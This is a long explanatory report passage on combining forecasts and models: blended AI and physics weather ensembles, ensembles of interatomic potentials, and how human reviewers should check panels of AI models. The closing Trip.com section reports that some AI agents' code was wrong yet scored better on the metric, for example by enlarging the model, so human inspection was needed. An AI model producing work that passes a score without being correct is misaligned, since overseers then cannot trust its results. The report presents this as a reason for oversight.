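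AI weather models instead learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes, and they need far less computing power to run. But most of them still depend on physics-based models. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models usually learn from reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that a physics-based model helps to produce.

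Shipway and colleagues at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, recommend adopting AI gradually. They are unsure how well AI models will forecast extreme events unlike any in their training data, and replacing a large forecasting system all at once is difficult. Running AI models alongside the existing ones and blending their forecasts is a less risky way to start.

### Spread and skill

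Forecasters check an ensemble by comparing its spread with its skill. Spread is how far the runs differ from one another, and skill here means how close their average comes to the measurement. If the ensemble represents the uncertainty well, the measured temperature should look like one more run, and over many forecasts the two quantities should match. The usual summary is

spread–skill ratio = √(average variance of the runs / average squared error of the ensemble mean).

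Suppose the runs have a standard deviation of 1 degree on each of four nights, and their average misses the measured temperature by 2, 1, 1 and 0 degrees. The average variance is 1 and the average squared error is 1.5, so the ratio of their square roots is 0.82. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is over-confident, because the spread of its runs understates the error, while a ratio above 1 means the spread overstates it.

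A ratio near 1 doesn't make a forecast accurate. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) built an ensemble from Aardvark, an AI model that forecasts directly from raw observations. The ensemble's ratio was 1.03 one day ahead, compared with 1.24 for the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but its error score was 71% worse than ECMWF's. The ratio is also an average, so an ensemble can understate its uncertainty about storms, overstate it for calm days, and still have a ratio of 1.

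That error score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures calibration and accuracy together. A temperature forecast implies a probability for every threshold, such as 40% for staying below 5°C and 70% for staying below 6°C. The CRPS squares the error of each of these probabilities and adds them up over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *o*(*t*))² d*t*.

*F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most *t*, and *o*(*t*) is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The CRPS in effect adds up the Brier scores for every temperature threshold. A lower score is better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error in degrees.

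### Four winter months at 130 British sites

In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026), Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues tested whether an AI ensemble improves a physics-based one. The researchers, from the University of Exeter and the Met Office, used forecasts of the midnight temperature at 130 UK sites from 1 October 2024 to 31 January 2025. They used October to fit corrections and the other three months to score the forecasts. The main comparison involved three ensembles.

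| Ensemble | Developer | Type | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK | Met Office | Physics-based, detailed model of the UK | 18 |
| IFS | ECMWF | Physics-based, global | 50 |
| AIFS-CRPS | ECMWF | AI, global | 50 |

The blend was a weighted average of the two ensembles' probabilities of exceeding each of 41 temperatures, from −10°C to 30°C. At each forecast range, the more accurate ensemble got 80% of the weight and the other got 20%. If MOGREPS-UK was the more accurate and gave a 30% chance of more than 5°C, and the AI ensemble gave 60%, the blend would give 36%.

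MOGREPS-UK was more accurate than the AI ensemble for forecasts one to four days ahead and less accurate on day five. The blend of the two was more accurate than either on all five days. Even on day one, when the AI ensemble was clearly less accurate than MOGREPS-UK, adding it improved the forecast at almost every site. The blend was also the most accurate for wind speed, and for temperature in a separate check in July 2025.

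The researchers also split the Brier score into calibration and the ability to tell different situations apart. The blend told situations apart better than either ensemble, and was about as well calibrated as the better calibrated of the two.

Two features of the test favour the blend slightly. Nkuiate and colleagues used the scores from the test months to decide which ensemble got 80% of the weight, whereas a weather service would have to use earlier months. This probably mattered little, since they only had to identify the better of two ensembles at each range. Some of the gain may also come from having more runs, because 18 runs describe the possible outcomes more coarsely than 68 and the scores do not correct for that.

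Blending MOGREPS-UK with ECMWF's physics-based IFS worked about as well as blending it with the AI ensemble, so the gain did not depend on the second ensemble being an AI. A blend of all three, weighted 50% MOGREPS-UK, 30% IFS and 20% AI ensemble, was the most accurate, especially from day two onwards.

### Why two ECMWF systems help each other less

The blend of the two ECMWF ensembles was less accurate than either blend with MOGREPS-UK at almost every range. Nkuiate and colleagues explain this with an exact formula for the score of a blend of two forecasts:

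CRPS of the blend = *w*₁ × CRPS₁ + *w*₂ × CRPS₂ − *w*₁*w*₂*C*.

*C* measures how much the two forecasts differ. It adds up the squared differences between their probabilities over all thresholds, and it is zero if the forecasts are identical.

Suppose one model forecasts 4°C, another forecasts 6°C, and the thermometer shows 5°C. Each model scores 1. An equal blend gives 4°C and 6°C a 50% chance each. *C* is 2, so the blend scores 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. If both models had forecast 4°C, *C* would be zero and the blend would score 1, no better than either model.

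A blend of two differing models can still score worse than the better one. If the forecasts are 6°C and 8°C and the thermometer again shows 5°C, the models score 1 and 3. *C* is still 2, so the blend scores 0.5 less than their average, or 1.5. With 80% of the weight on the better model, a blend beats that model only if *C* is more than 1.25 times the gap between the two models' scores.

For forecasts two days ahead, differences between the members lowered the score by about 12% when MOGREPS-UK was blended with AIFS-CRPS, by 11% when it was blended with IFS, and by 9% when the two ECMWF ensembles, AIFS-CRPS and IFS, were blended. The reduction was probably smallest for the ECMWF pair because AIFS-CRPS was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced with the IFS model, and can therefore inherit some of that model's errors. The Met Office developed the model behind MOGREPS-UK separately.

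But shared errors explain only part of the difference in accuracy. MOGREPS-UK was the best single ensemble on most days, so any blend that gave it 80% of the weight started with better forecasts on average. Nkuiate and colleagues found that this advantage mattered more than the differences in *C*. MOGREPS-UK also has a much finer grid than the two ECMWF ensembles, which could partly explain why its errors differ from theirs.

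An Australian test shows that an AI model can add useful information to physics-based models even when it is related to them. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts with measurements at 569 weather stations over about sixteen weeks. They blended two physics-based ECMWF forecasts, one from a single detailed run and one from an ensemble, and then added a single forecast from ECMWF's AI model. They fitted the weights on half the data and tested them on the other half.

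The two physics-based forecasts combined were about as accurate as the better one alone. Adding the AI forecast significantly improved accuracy, even when it was not the most accurate of the three. Calibration was about equally good for every model and blend.

### Calibrating before and after blending

A weather service can correct each ensemble before blending it, correct the finished blend, or do both. Nkuiate and colleagues used a common method that replaces the runs with a bell curve:

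mean = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × average of the runs,

variance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × variance of the runs.

The four numbers *a*₀, *a*₁, *b*₀ and *b*₁ are fitted separately for each site and forecast range to minimise the CRPS on past forecasts. Suppose the runs average 6°C with a standard deviation of 0.8°C, and past forecasts for that site were half a degree too warm and had too small a spread. With *a*₀ = −0.5, *a*₁ = 1, *b*₀ = 0.5 and *b*₁ = 1.2, the corrected forecast is 5.5°C with a standard deviation of 1.1°C.

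This part of the study blended a different pair, the AI ensemble and the Met Office's coarser global ensemble, with equal weights. Correcting each ensemble before blending made both of them and the blend more accurate. Correcting the blend afterwards improved it further, mainly at short range. That fits the earlier result that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated.

### Blends in daily use

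In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put into operation an ensemble that pools 31 runs of its physics-based ensemble with 31 runs of an AI ensemble. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), the AI ensemble needs only 9% as much computing power as the physics-based one. The pooled ensemble outperforms each of them on most major measures. NOAA was still working on the range of outcomes that the AI ensemble produces.

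NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* explains that the AI ensemble uses a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast model and takes its starting conditions from the physics-based ensemble, so the two halves are not fully separate. If those conditions misplace a storm over the Pacific, for example, all 62 runs may start with the same mistake.

Forecasters can also combine the models while they run. In *spectral nudging*, an AI model's forecast of large-scale weather patterns steers a physics-based model, which computes the finer detail. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) tested this with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 207 forecasts of wind speed several kilometres above the ground. Steering the ensemble reduced the error by about as much as switching to ECMWF's AI ensemble did. It also largely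 preserved the balance between spread and error, whereas the AI ensemble had far too much spread at short range.

The US National Weather Service combines many forecasts in its National Blend of Models. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) reports that AI models from ECMWF and NOAA joined the blend on May 5, 2026. These AI models contribute to the blend's forecasts of temperature, wind speed and precipitation, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-24 Updated* (2026).

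Less than three months later, the service had to correct the blend. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-70* (2026) describes abnormal temperature and humidity values, especially when the seasons were changing and near coasts and the Great Lakes. In response, the service gave less weight to older days when calibrating the forecasts and removed an Australian model from the temperature calculations. The notice does not attribute the problem to the AI models. The episode shows how a correction fitted to recent weather can become outdated when the season changes, and how daily measurements let a service detect the resulting errors.

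The Met Office has been slower to add AI. *Value of including AI weather models within a multi-model probabilistic blend* (Sop, Evans and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources in its operational blend as of June 2026, none of them an AI model.

### Interatomic potentials and the calculations behind them

An engineer can study a new alloy by simulating its atoms. The simulation uses an interatomic potential, which is a formula or trained model that calculates the atoms' energy from their positions. The force on each atom depends on how the energy changes as that atom moves. The simulation moves every atom a tiny step according to these forces, recalculates the forces, and repeats this many thousands of times. The engineer can then use the results to calculate properties such as density.

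AI potentials learn energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations. Exact calculations are far too slow for most materials, so researchers use density-functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking each one. DFT's exchange–correlation functional has no known exact formula that is practical to use. Researchers have developed many approximations, and the best one depends on the material and the property.

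A potential can therefore be wrong for two reasons:

error against experiment = (potential − DFT) + (DFT − experiment).

Suppose an aluminium alloy has a measured density of 2.70 grams per cubic centimetre, but one version of DFT gives 2.60. Five potentials trained on results from that version might give densities between 2.59 and 2.61. They would agree closely, but all would be too low by about 0.1. A sixth potential trained on the same calculations would probably have about the same error.

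### Eleven potentials and their disagreement

Training a large potential is expensive, but developers have already released more than twenty. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, combined eleven of them and used their disagreement as a warning sign. For each arrangement of atoms, they calculated

disagreement = √(*w*₁*d*₁² + … + *w*₁₁*d*₁₁²).

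For each potential, *d* is the largest difference, across all atoms, between the force that potential predicts and the average prediction. The weights *w* add up to 1 and are larger for the more accurate potentials.

On a test set of more than a million arrangements, the rank correlation between disagreement and the actual error in the forces was 0.87. Liu and colleagues chose eleven potentials partly because that number did well on this test set, so 0.87 may be slightly too high. But the correlation was similar on other collections. On inorganic compounds it was 0.88, on metals and alloys it reached 0.92, and on a mixed group of other materials it was 0.82.

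This signal is strong enough to help decide which predictions to refer for checking. For an alloy of tungsten, tantalum, chromium and vanadium, discarding the fewer than 5% of arrangements on which the models disagreed most cut the typical force error from 10 to below 0.1 electronvolts per ångström. Liu and colleagues also used disagreement to decide where new DFT calculations were worth the computing time. They trained a fast potential for tungsten using DFT for about 4% of the data and the best existing potentials for the rest. It was about as accurate as one trained entirely on DFT.

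The disagreement among the eleven potentials was more useful than their average. The best single potential matched or beat the average at nearly every level of coverage, so Liu and colleagues took their predictions from the best potentials and used the others only to decide when to trust those predictions. An engineer with one clearly superior model could do the same.

All of these errors are relative to DFT. If the DFT calculation is wrong, the eleven potentials can agree on the wrong answer, and the correlation of 0.87 does not measure how often that happens.

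### PET-UAFD: five versions of the reference calculation

In *Errors that matter*, Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) designed an ensemble, PET-UAFD, to estimate the error against experiment. It combines five potentials trained on five versions of DFT. The versions make different approximations, so disagreement between the potentials can reveal some of the uncertainty in DFT itself.

The researchers calibrated the ensemble on measurements of simple substances. They used the energy needed to separate each of 222 molecules into atoms, and the corresponding energy, atomic spacing and stiffness of 44 solids. They looked for the mixture of the five potentials that best matched these measurements, and for the amount of variation in the mixture that would make the spread of its predictions match its actual errors.

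The result is one central mixture and four variants. To predict a new property, the researchers simulate it with all five and calculate

uncertainty = √((*z*₁ − *z*₀)² + (*z*₂ − *z*₀)² + (*z*₃ − *z*₀)² + (*z*₄ − *z*₀)²),

where *z*₀ is the central prediction and the other *z*s come from the variants. For liquid gallium just above its melting point, the central density is 6.01 grams per cubic centimetre and the variants give 6.21, 5.92, 6.01 and 6.04. The uncertainty is therefore 0.22, and the measured density of 6.08 is well within it.

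Kellner and colleagues tested the system on 21 liquids, including water, molten salt and many molten metals. The test was demanding because the calibration had used only molecules and solids, with no liquid densities. They left arsenic out of the density comparison because three of the original potentials failed to simulate it properly.

| Potential | Typical error in density (g/cm³) |
|---|---|
| Trained on PBEsol | 0.80 |
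| Trained on PBE+U | 0.57 |
| Trained on PBE | 0.56 |
| Trained on r²SCAN | 0.52 |
| Trained on r²SCAN-D3 | 0.44 |
| Central mixture | 0.44 |

The mixture was no more accurate than its best member. This is unsurprising, since calibration gave the r²SCAN-D3 potential a weight of 1.01 and the other four small weights that nearly cancelled out. The mixture did provide an estimate of its own error.

Those uncertainty estimates were informative but somewhat too small. Excluding arsenic, there are 24 densities, because some liquids appear at several temperatures. The measured value was within one stated uncertainty of the prediction in 11 cases and within two in 23. Errors that followed a bell curve with the stated width would give about 16 and 23. The prediction for chromium was far too low (4.83 against a measured 6.27), but the ensemble gave it a large uncertainty of 1.64, so a user would have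 known not to rely on it.

### Errors that all five potentials share

Only liquid gallium arsenide, a semiconductor, had a measured density more than two uncertainties from the prediction. PET-UAFD predicted 4.96 with an uncertainty of 0.24, but the measured density is 5.71. All five original potentials gave densities that were too low, between 4.54 and 5.21, so no weighted average of them with positive weights could have reached the measured value.

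The five potentials often erred in the same direction. Kellner and colleagues list their separate predictions for 23 of the 24 densities. For ten of these densities, all five predictions were too high or all five were too low. If each prediction had been equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, this would have happened only once or twice.

The five potentials use different reference calculations, but they share an architecture and all started from one model already trained on a large set of DFT calculations. They were therefore not trained independently, even in the narrow sense of starting from separate random weights. All five also directly include only the neighbours within 4.5 ångströms of each atom. In solid potassium, rubidium, strontium, caesium and barium, important neighbours are further away than that, and using another version of DFT would not solve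 this problem.

Kellner and colleagues removed these five solids from the calibration data. They also removed carbon and vanadium, because the potentials agreed closely on their stiffness but were far from the measured values. Removing such cases makes the fit more stable, but it also excludes the confident mistakes that a user most needs to know about, so the calibration results look better than they would for an arbitrary material. Even without the outliers, errors in the energy that holds solids together were about twice the stated uncertainty where the ensemble was most confident.

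The measurements have errors too. Two sources for the density of liquid vanadium differ by 0.2, more than PET-UAFD's stated uncertainty of 0.13. Kellner and colleagues attribute some apparent failures in predicting how atoms are arranged in liquids to unreliable measurements, such as those of molten salt. For titanium, where they found better data, they concede that the ensemble was probably over-confident.

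### When the atoms are in unfamiliar positions

Disagreement can also fail as a warning about the other part of the error, the gap between a potential and DFT. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested this on three forms of carbon: diamond, graphite and graphene, which is a single layer of graphite. They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways:

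- training each network on a different random sample of the data
- starting each network from different random weights
- switching off random parts of one network
- saving one network at different points in its training

The four methods performed about equally well on arrangements similar to the training data. The researchers then stretched and compressed each crystal by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with DFT. The predictions for graphite and graphene were good near the normal spacing, but the errors grew under strong stretching or compression. The disagreement between networks often grew too little to reveal these errors, and in some cases it levelled off or shrank.

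The ensembles did worse on diamond, where most of the DFT energies lay outside their stated uncertainty. The energy should have risen as the crystal was stretched, but the networks predicted that it would level off. Including diamond in the training data was not enough, because the 759 arrangements used hardly overlapped with the stretched and compressed crystals.

Disagreement may be a better warning of error when the potentials differ in design and training data. When Liu and colleagues tested their eleven potentials on tungsten atoms pushed unusually close together, both the disagreement and the errors were large. But in their tests, disagreement was more weakly linked to error in carbon than in other materials. Carbon was also a problem in the other two studies, including PET-UAFD, where the potentials agreed on the wrong stiffness.

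An engineer who simulates a new alloy for the bracket should therefore check whether the training data included similar arrangements of atoms, such as the stretched metal near a crack. Measuring a property that the simulation predicts, such as density, is also worthwhile. If the potentials all overestimate it or all underestimate it, their agreement on the alloy's strength deserves less trust.

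## Human review: which cases people should see

An engineer who can measure an alloy's density may catch an error that every model shares. Most panels of models have no such measurement for each case, so institutions rely on people instead. The usual rule is to send a case to a reviewer when the models disagree and to accept the answer when they agree.

### Errors that no reviewer sees

Suppose a factory uses a panel of models to inspect 10,000 brackets. The models disagree on 3,000, which go to reviewers, and are unanimous on 7,000. If 9% of the unanimous answers are wrong, about the rate Kohli measured for nine language-model judges, 630 errors go unreviewed. The overall error rate would then be at least 6.3%, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

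*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three AI agents that considered an infant who was well at birth and fell ill after starting baby food. The agents were labelled as specialists in paediatrics, genetics and neonatology, but all ran on Qwen-3. All three diagnosed galactosemia, an inherited inability to process a sugar that comes from milk, because they assumed that baby food had introduced lactose. But the infant would already have been getting lactose from milk, so the illness should have begun much earlier. If only disagreements were referred to people, the diagnosis would have been accepted without review.

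Reviewers should still prioritize disagreements. If 30% of the answers on the disputed brackets are wrong, a reviewer finds an error in about one of every three, compared with one of every eleven when the models are unanimous. But reviewers should also check a random sample of the agreed cases, because there is no other way to find out how many of those are wrong.

### How many agreed cases to audit

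An audit picks agreed cases at random and establishes the right answer for each. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about

audits = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

For an error rate near 9%, this gives the following numbers.

| Margin of error | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| ±5 percentage points | 126 |
| ±3 | 350 |
| ±2 | 787 |
| ±1 | 3,147 |

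Halving the margin takes four times as many audits. The formula assumes a very large supply of cases. With only 7,000 to draw from, about 2,170 audits are enough for the last row.

Exposing a serious problem takes far fewer audits than showing that a panel is good. If 9% of agreed answers are wrong, 32 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the engineer needs 299 random audits without an error. In the earlier cost example, skipping the rig test made sense at that level, so an audit that finds a 9% error rate means testing the agreed brackets too.

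Audits measure errors but remove few of them. Checking 350 of the 7,000 agreed brackets would catch only about 32 of the 630 errors.

The auditors' mistakes also distort the estimate. If they misjudge 5% of brackets, independently of the panel, they will dispute about 13% of the agreed answers when only 9% are wrong. If they tend to make the same mistakes as the panel, they will confirm its errors and the estimate will be too low. Using the rig instead of auditors avoids both problems.

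### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another design has a person judge every case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse a procedure with three steps:

1. A person and a machine judge the case separately, without seeing each other's answers.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

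At least one person therefore always supports the final answer. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the machine, and suppose that all errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the machine are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is too:

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

If all three judges are right 80% of the time, the tree's accuracy is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or 89.6%. The first two judges disagree on 32% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.32 people per case. A vote among three people, with the third joining only to break a tie, is equally accurate but needs an average of 2.32 people per case.

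Shared errors weaken the tree. Berger and colleagues model them by letting the machine and the second person each copy the first person's answer some of the time. The copying is a mathematical device; in practice, a misleading drawing could cause the shared errors. The results below are for the case where everyone is still right 80% of the time.

| Chance of copying | Final answers right | Cases needing a second person | Agreed answers that are wrong |
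|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 32% | 5.9% |
| 25% | 85.4% | 24% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 82.4% | 16% | 14.3% |

As the errors overlap more, the second person has less to do, so a manager who watched only the workload would think the process was improving.

### When people should check a unanimous panel

Rearranging the formula shows that the tree is more accurate than the machine alone only when the machine's odds of being right are lower than the square of one person's odds. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4:1, so they improve on a machine only if its odds are below 16:1, meaning it is right less than 94.1% of the time.

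The 7,000 unanimous brackets are within that limit, because the panel is right on 91% of them. Suppose people check them all using the tree. The first person disputes 504 of the 630 errors, and the second confirms 403 of those objections. The first person also disputes 1,274 of the 6,370 right answers, and the second wrongly supports 255 of those objections. The process therefore removes a net 148 errors and takes almost 8,800 human judgements.

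Even that modest gain depends on people judging the panel's errors as accurately as they judge other brackets. If the brackets that every model gets wrong are also hard for people, and each person gets only half of them right, the two reviewers correct about 158 errors and still introduce 255, so the factory would be better off without the review. Testing a smaller number of unanimous brackets on the rig would do more good.

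Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the machine alone on all six datasets, so accuracy alone would not justify involving people in these tasks. The reasons to involve them are accountability, legal duties of oversight, and the risk that the machine fails in a way the test data do not contain.

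An institution can control which mistakes it makes by setting the machine's cutoff. If the machine calls a bracket weak unless it is very confident the bracket is sound, a weak bracket gets through only when both people call it sound. The review then rejects more brackets that are sound, but that may be acceptable when a broken bracket is expensive.

### The tree compared with AI advice

Most institutions currently use AI as an adviser to one person, who sees the model's answer and then decides. A second study by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI advice.

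| Task | Model alone right | Tree's gain over AI advice (points) | People per case in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 1.49 |
| Criminal rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 1.38 |
| Skin cancer, first dataset | 83% | 4.7 | 1.35 |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 1.42 |
| Skin cancer, second dataset | 80% | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| News headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 1.48 |
| Bowel lesions, expert doctors | 79% | 2.2 | 1.20 |
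| Mood of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 1.22 |
| Bowel lesions, less experienced doctors | 79% | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| Mood of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | 1.30 |

The average gain was about 4.5 points. The gains for the first skin-cancer dataset, headlines, less experienced bowel doctors and beer reviews could be due to chance. The tree also used 20% to 49% more human judgements, so part of its advantage comes from those extra judgements.

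The rest comes from how each method handles disagreement. When the model was right and a person's first answer was wrong, people who saw the model's advice adopted it only 34% of the time. The second person in the tree, who had not seen any advice, chose the right answer 71% of the time.

The result reversed on cases the model got wrong, where the tree was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice. In those cases, people who had started with the right answer kept it 80% of the time, while the second person in the tree chose the right answer only 47% of the time. The tree was still more accurate across all cases because the model was right on 77% of them. An average like this can point to the wrong design when errors are rare but serious.

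The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who the second person is. It was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice when the second person was a strong performer, but one to three points less accurate when the second person was a weak one. A hospital or factory with one outstanding expert should therefore save that person for the disputed cases.

Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with advice that came with explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in three. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified correctly only 51% of the time, too close to guessing for their opinion to settle a disagreement. Both studies used a single model for each task, so an institution that replaces that model with a panel of models should test the arrangement again.

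### Diagnoses that doctors catch and models miss

Medicine has the best evidence on whether people's errors differ from those of a whole panel of models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models on 2,133 written cases. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. Each physician or model gave up to five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood. A program matched different names for the same disease and added up the disease's points. The points depended on the rank of the diagnosis and the weight of its source, which was based on past accuracy. If a source with a weight of 0.6 ranked a disease second, that disease got 0.6/2 = 0.3 points.

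The five models together outperformed 85% of the physicians, yet adding one physician still improved the result. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five listed it 55% to 65% of the time. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely to rank the same disease first than two models were.

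A physician can help here without being more accurate than the panel, because mistakes are spread across thousands of possible diagnoses. A yes/no question about a bracket has only one wrong answer, so the engineer can expect a smaller benefit. Zöller and colleagues also caution that editors selected the cases partly for their teaching value, so the gains are probably larger than they would be in a clinic.

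The physicians in that study never saw the models' answers, so it did not test whether they could recognise a wrong one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who reviewed an AI system's advice corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors. They sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, but every physician improved on balance.

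Access to a good model does not guarantee that people will perform better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

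### Weighting people by their confidence

A person's answer is more useful if it comes with a reliable statement of confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task in which 171 neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 models tried to predict research results. Each question showed two versions of a paper's abstract, one real and one with altered findings. The experts chose the version they thought was real and rated their confidence. Each model chose the version whose text it predicted better, and the size of the difference was used as its confidence.

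A simple formula combined the answers:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

*P* is the probability that the first version is real. Each *x* is one member's confidence, positive if that member chose the first version and negative if not. The *b*s are weights learned from other questions. Suppose a confident expert chooses the first version and contributes +1.8, while an unsure model chooses the second and contributes −0.5. With *b*₀ at zero, the total is 1.3, so the probability that the first version is real is 79%.

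The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every combination of models. When Yáñez and colleagues counted only the choices, not the confidence behind them, adding an expert no longer helped reliably. The experts' accuracy rose mainly when their confidence was high. They were right 63% of the time at low confidence, 67% at moderate and 82% at high. But in a separate test with blurred photographs, leaving out confidence did no harm.

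Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only somewhat better than the experts, because people can add little to a model that is far better than they are. Their result therefore supports asking reviewers how sure they are, but an institution whose panel of models is much stronger than its reviewers has to check whether the reviewers' answers still help.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. In an experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

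Experts are susceptible too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made twelve of the next forty wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
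|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often, so these figures do not describe ordinary practice. They do show that a qualified reviewer can fail to act as an independent check. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, by contrast, people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. An institution has to measure which of the two mistakes its own reviewers make.

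### Does "five models agree" make it worse?

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to panels of one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered first, then saw the advisers' predictions and reasons, and could change their answers. The advisers were small statistical models, each right 70% of the time.

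A larger panel did not by itself make people follow the advice more. Unanimity did, as the results for panels of three show.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong panel: 3–0 | 2–1 | Switched to a right panel's answer: 3–0 | 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Second date | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three advisers were wrong, people gave up correct answers much more often than when one adviser dissented. On two of the three tasks, a single dissenter in a panel of five also made people less likely to change their answers. A three-to-two split mostly confused people and did not improve their accuracy.

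Following a unanimous panel can be sensible if unanimous answers are more often right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and showed them a verdict from GPT-5.1. Half the participants also saw two partial verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more.

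Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was correct, but it still persuaded people. Participants who saw the partial verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The change came from cars on which the partial verdicts agreed. Seeing them disagree had no effect on decisions. Written explanations also led people to accept more correct advice, but did not help them spot wrong advice.

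A model's agreement with the reviewer can be just as misleading. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AI models. When one model agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

Showing reviewers that five models agree therefore probably makes unanimous errors harder to catch, although neither Tsuchiya and Baba nor Mishra and colleagues tested professionals with a panel of five language models. Asking reviewers to write down their own answer first does not fully solve this, because Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did so and still abandoned correct answers. It is safer to keep the reviewer's first answer on record and, if it conflicts with the panel's, send the case to a second person who has seen neither answer. Auditors of cases where the models agree should not see the panel's answer either.

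### Three models and a scientist at Trip.com

In its own research, the travel company Trip.com has used disagreement between AI models to decide which cases to refer to people. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, Wu and Hsieh (2026) describe a project to improve the system that ranks accommodation in search results. AI agents proposed changes, wrote the code, trained new versions on cloud computers and analysed the results.

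A single model did the routine work. For two decisions, which idea to try next and whether to keep a change, the system separately asked GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 for an answer and a short reason. The majority decided, but if the models disagreed about the direction of the work, a human scientist read their reasons and made the decision. This happened on only a small fraction of decisions. Wu and Hsieh saw too little benefit to justify paying for three models on routine tasks.

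They scored each version by how well it ranked the results that users went on to click or book. A redesign by human engineers had taken about a month and raised the score by 0.118 points on a 100-point scale. The AI-driven process added another 0.083 points in about a week but used roughly ten times as much computing time. In the company's experience, a gain of 0.1 points on this test had meant about 0.1% more bookings. These results come from single runs, and Wu and Hsieh did not compare the three-model vote with one model deciding alone, so the project does not show that voting contributed to the gain.

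Some of the agents' code was wrong but scored better anyway, for example because it made the ranking model larger. Such a change could win a vote based on the score, so the scientist also had to inspect code that the models voted to keep. The agents wrote notes on each version to make this easier.

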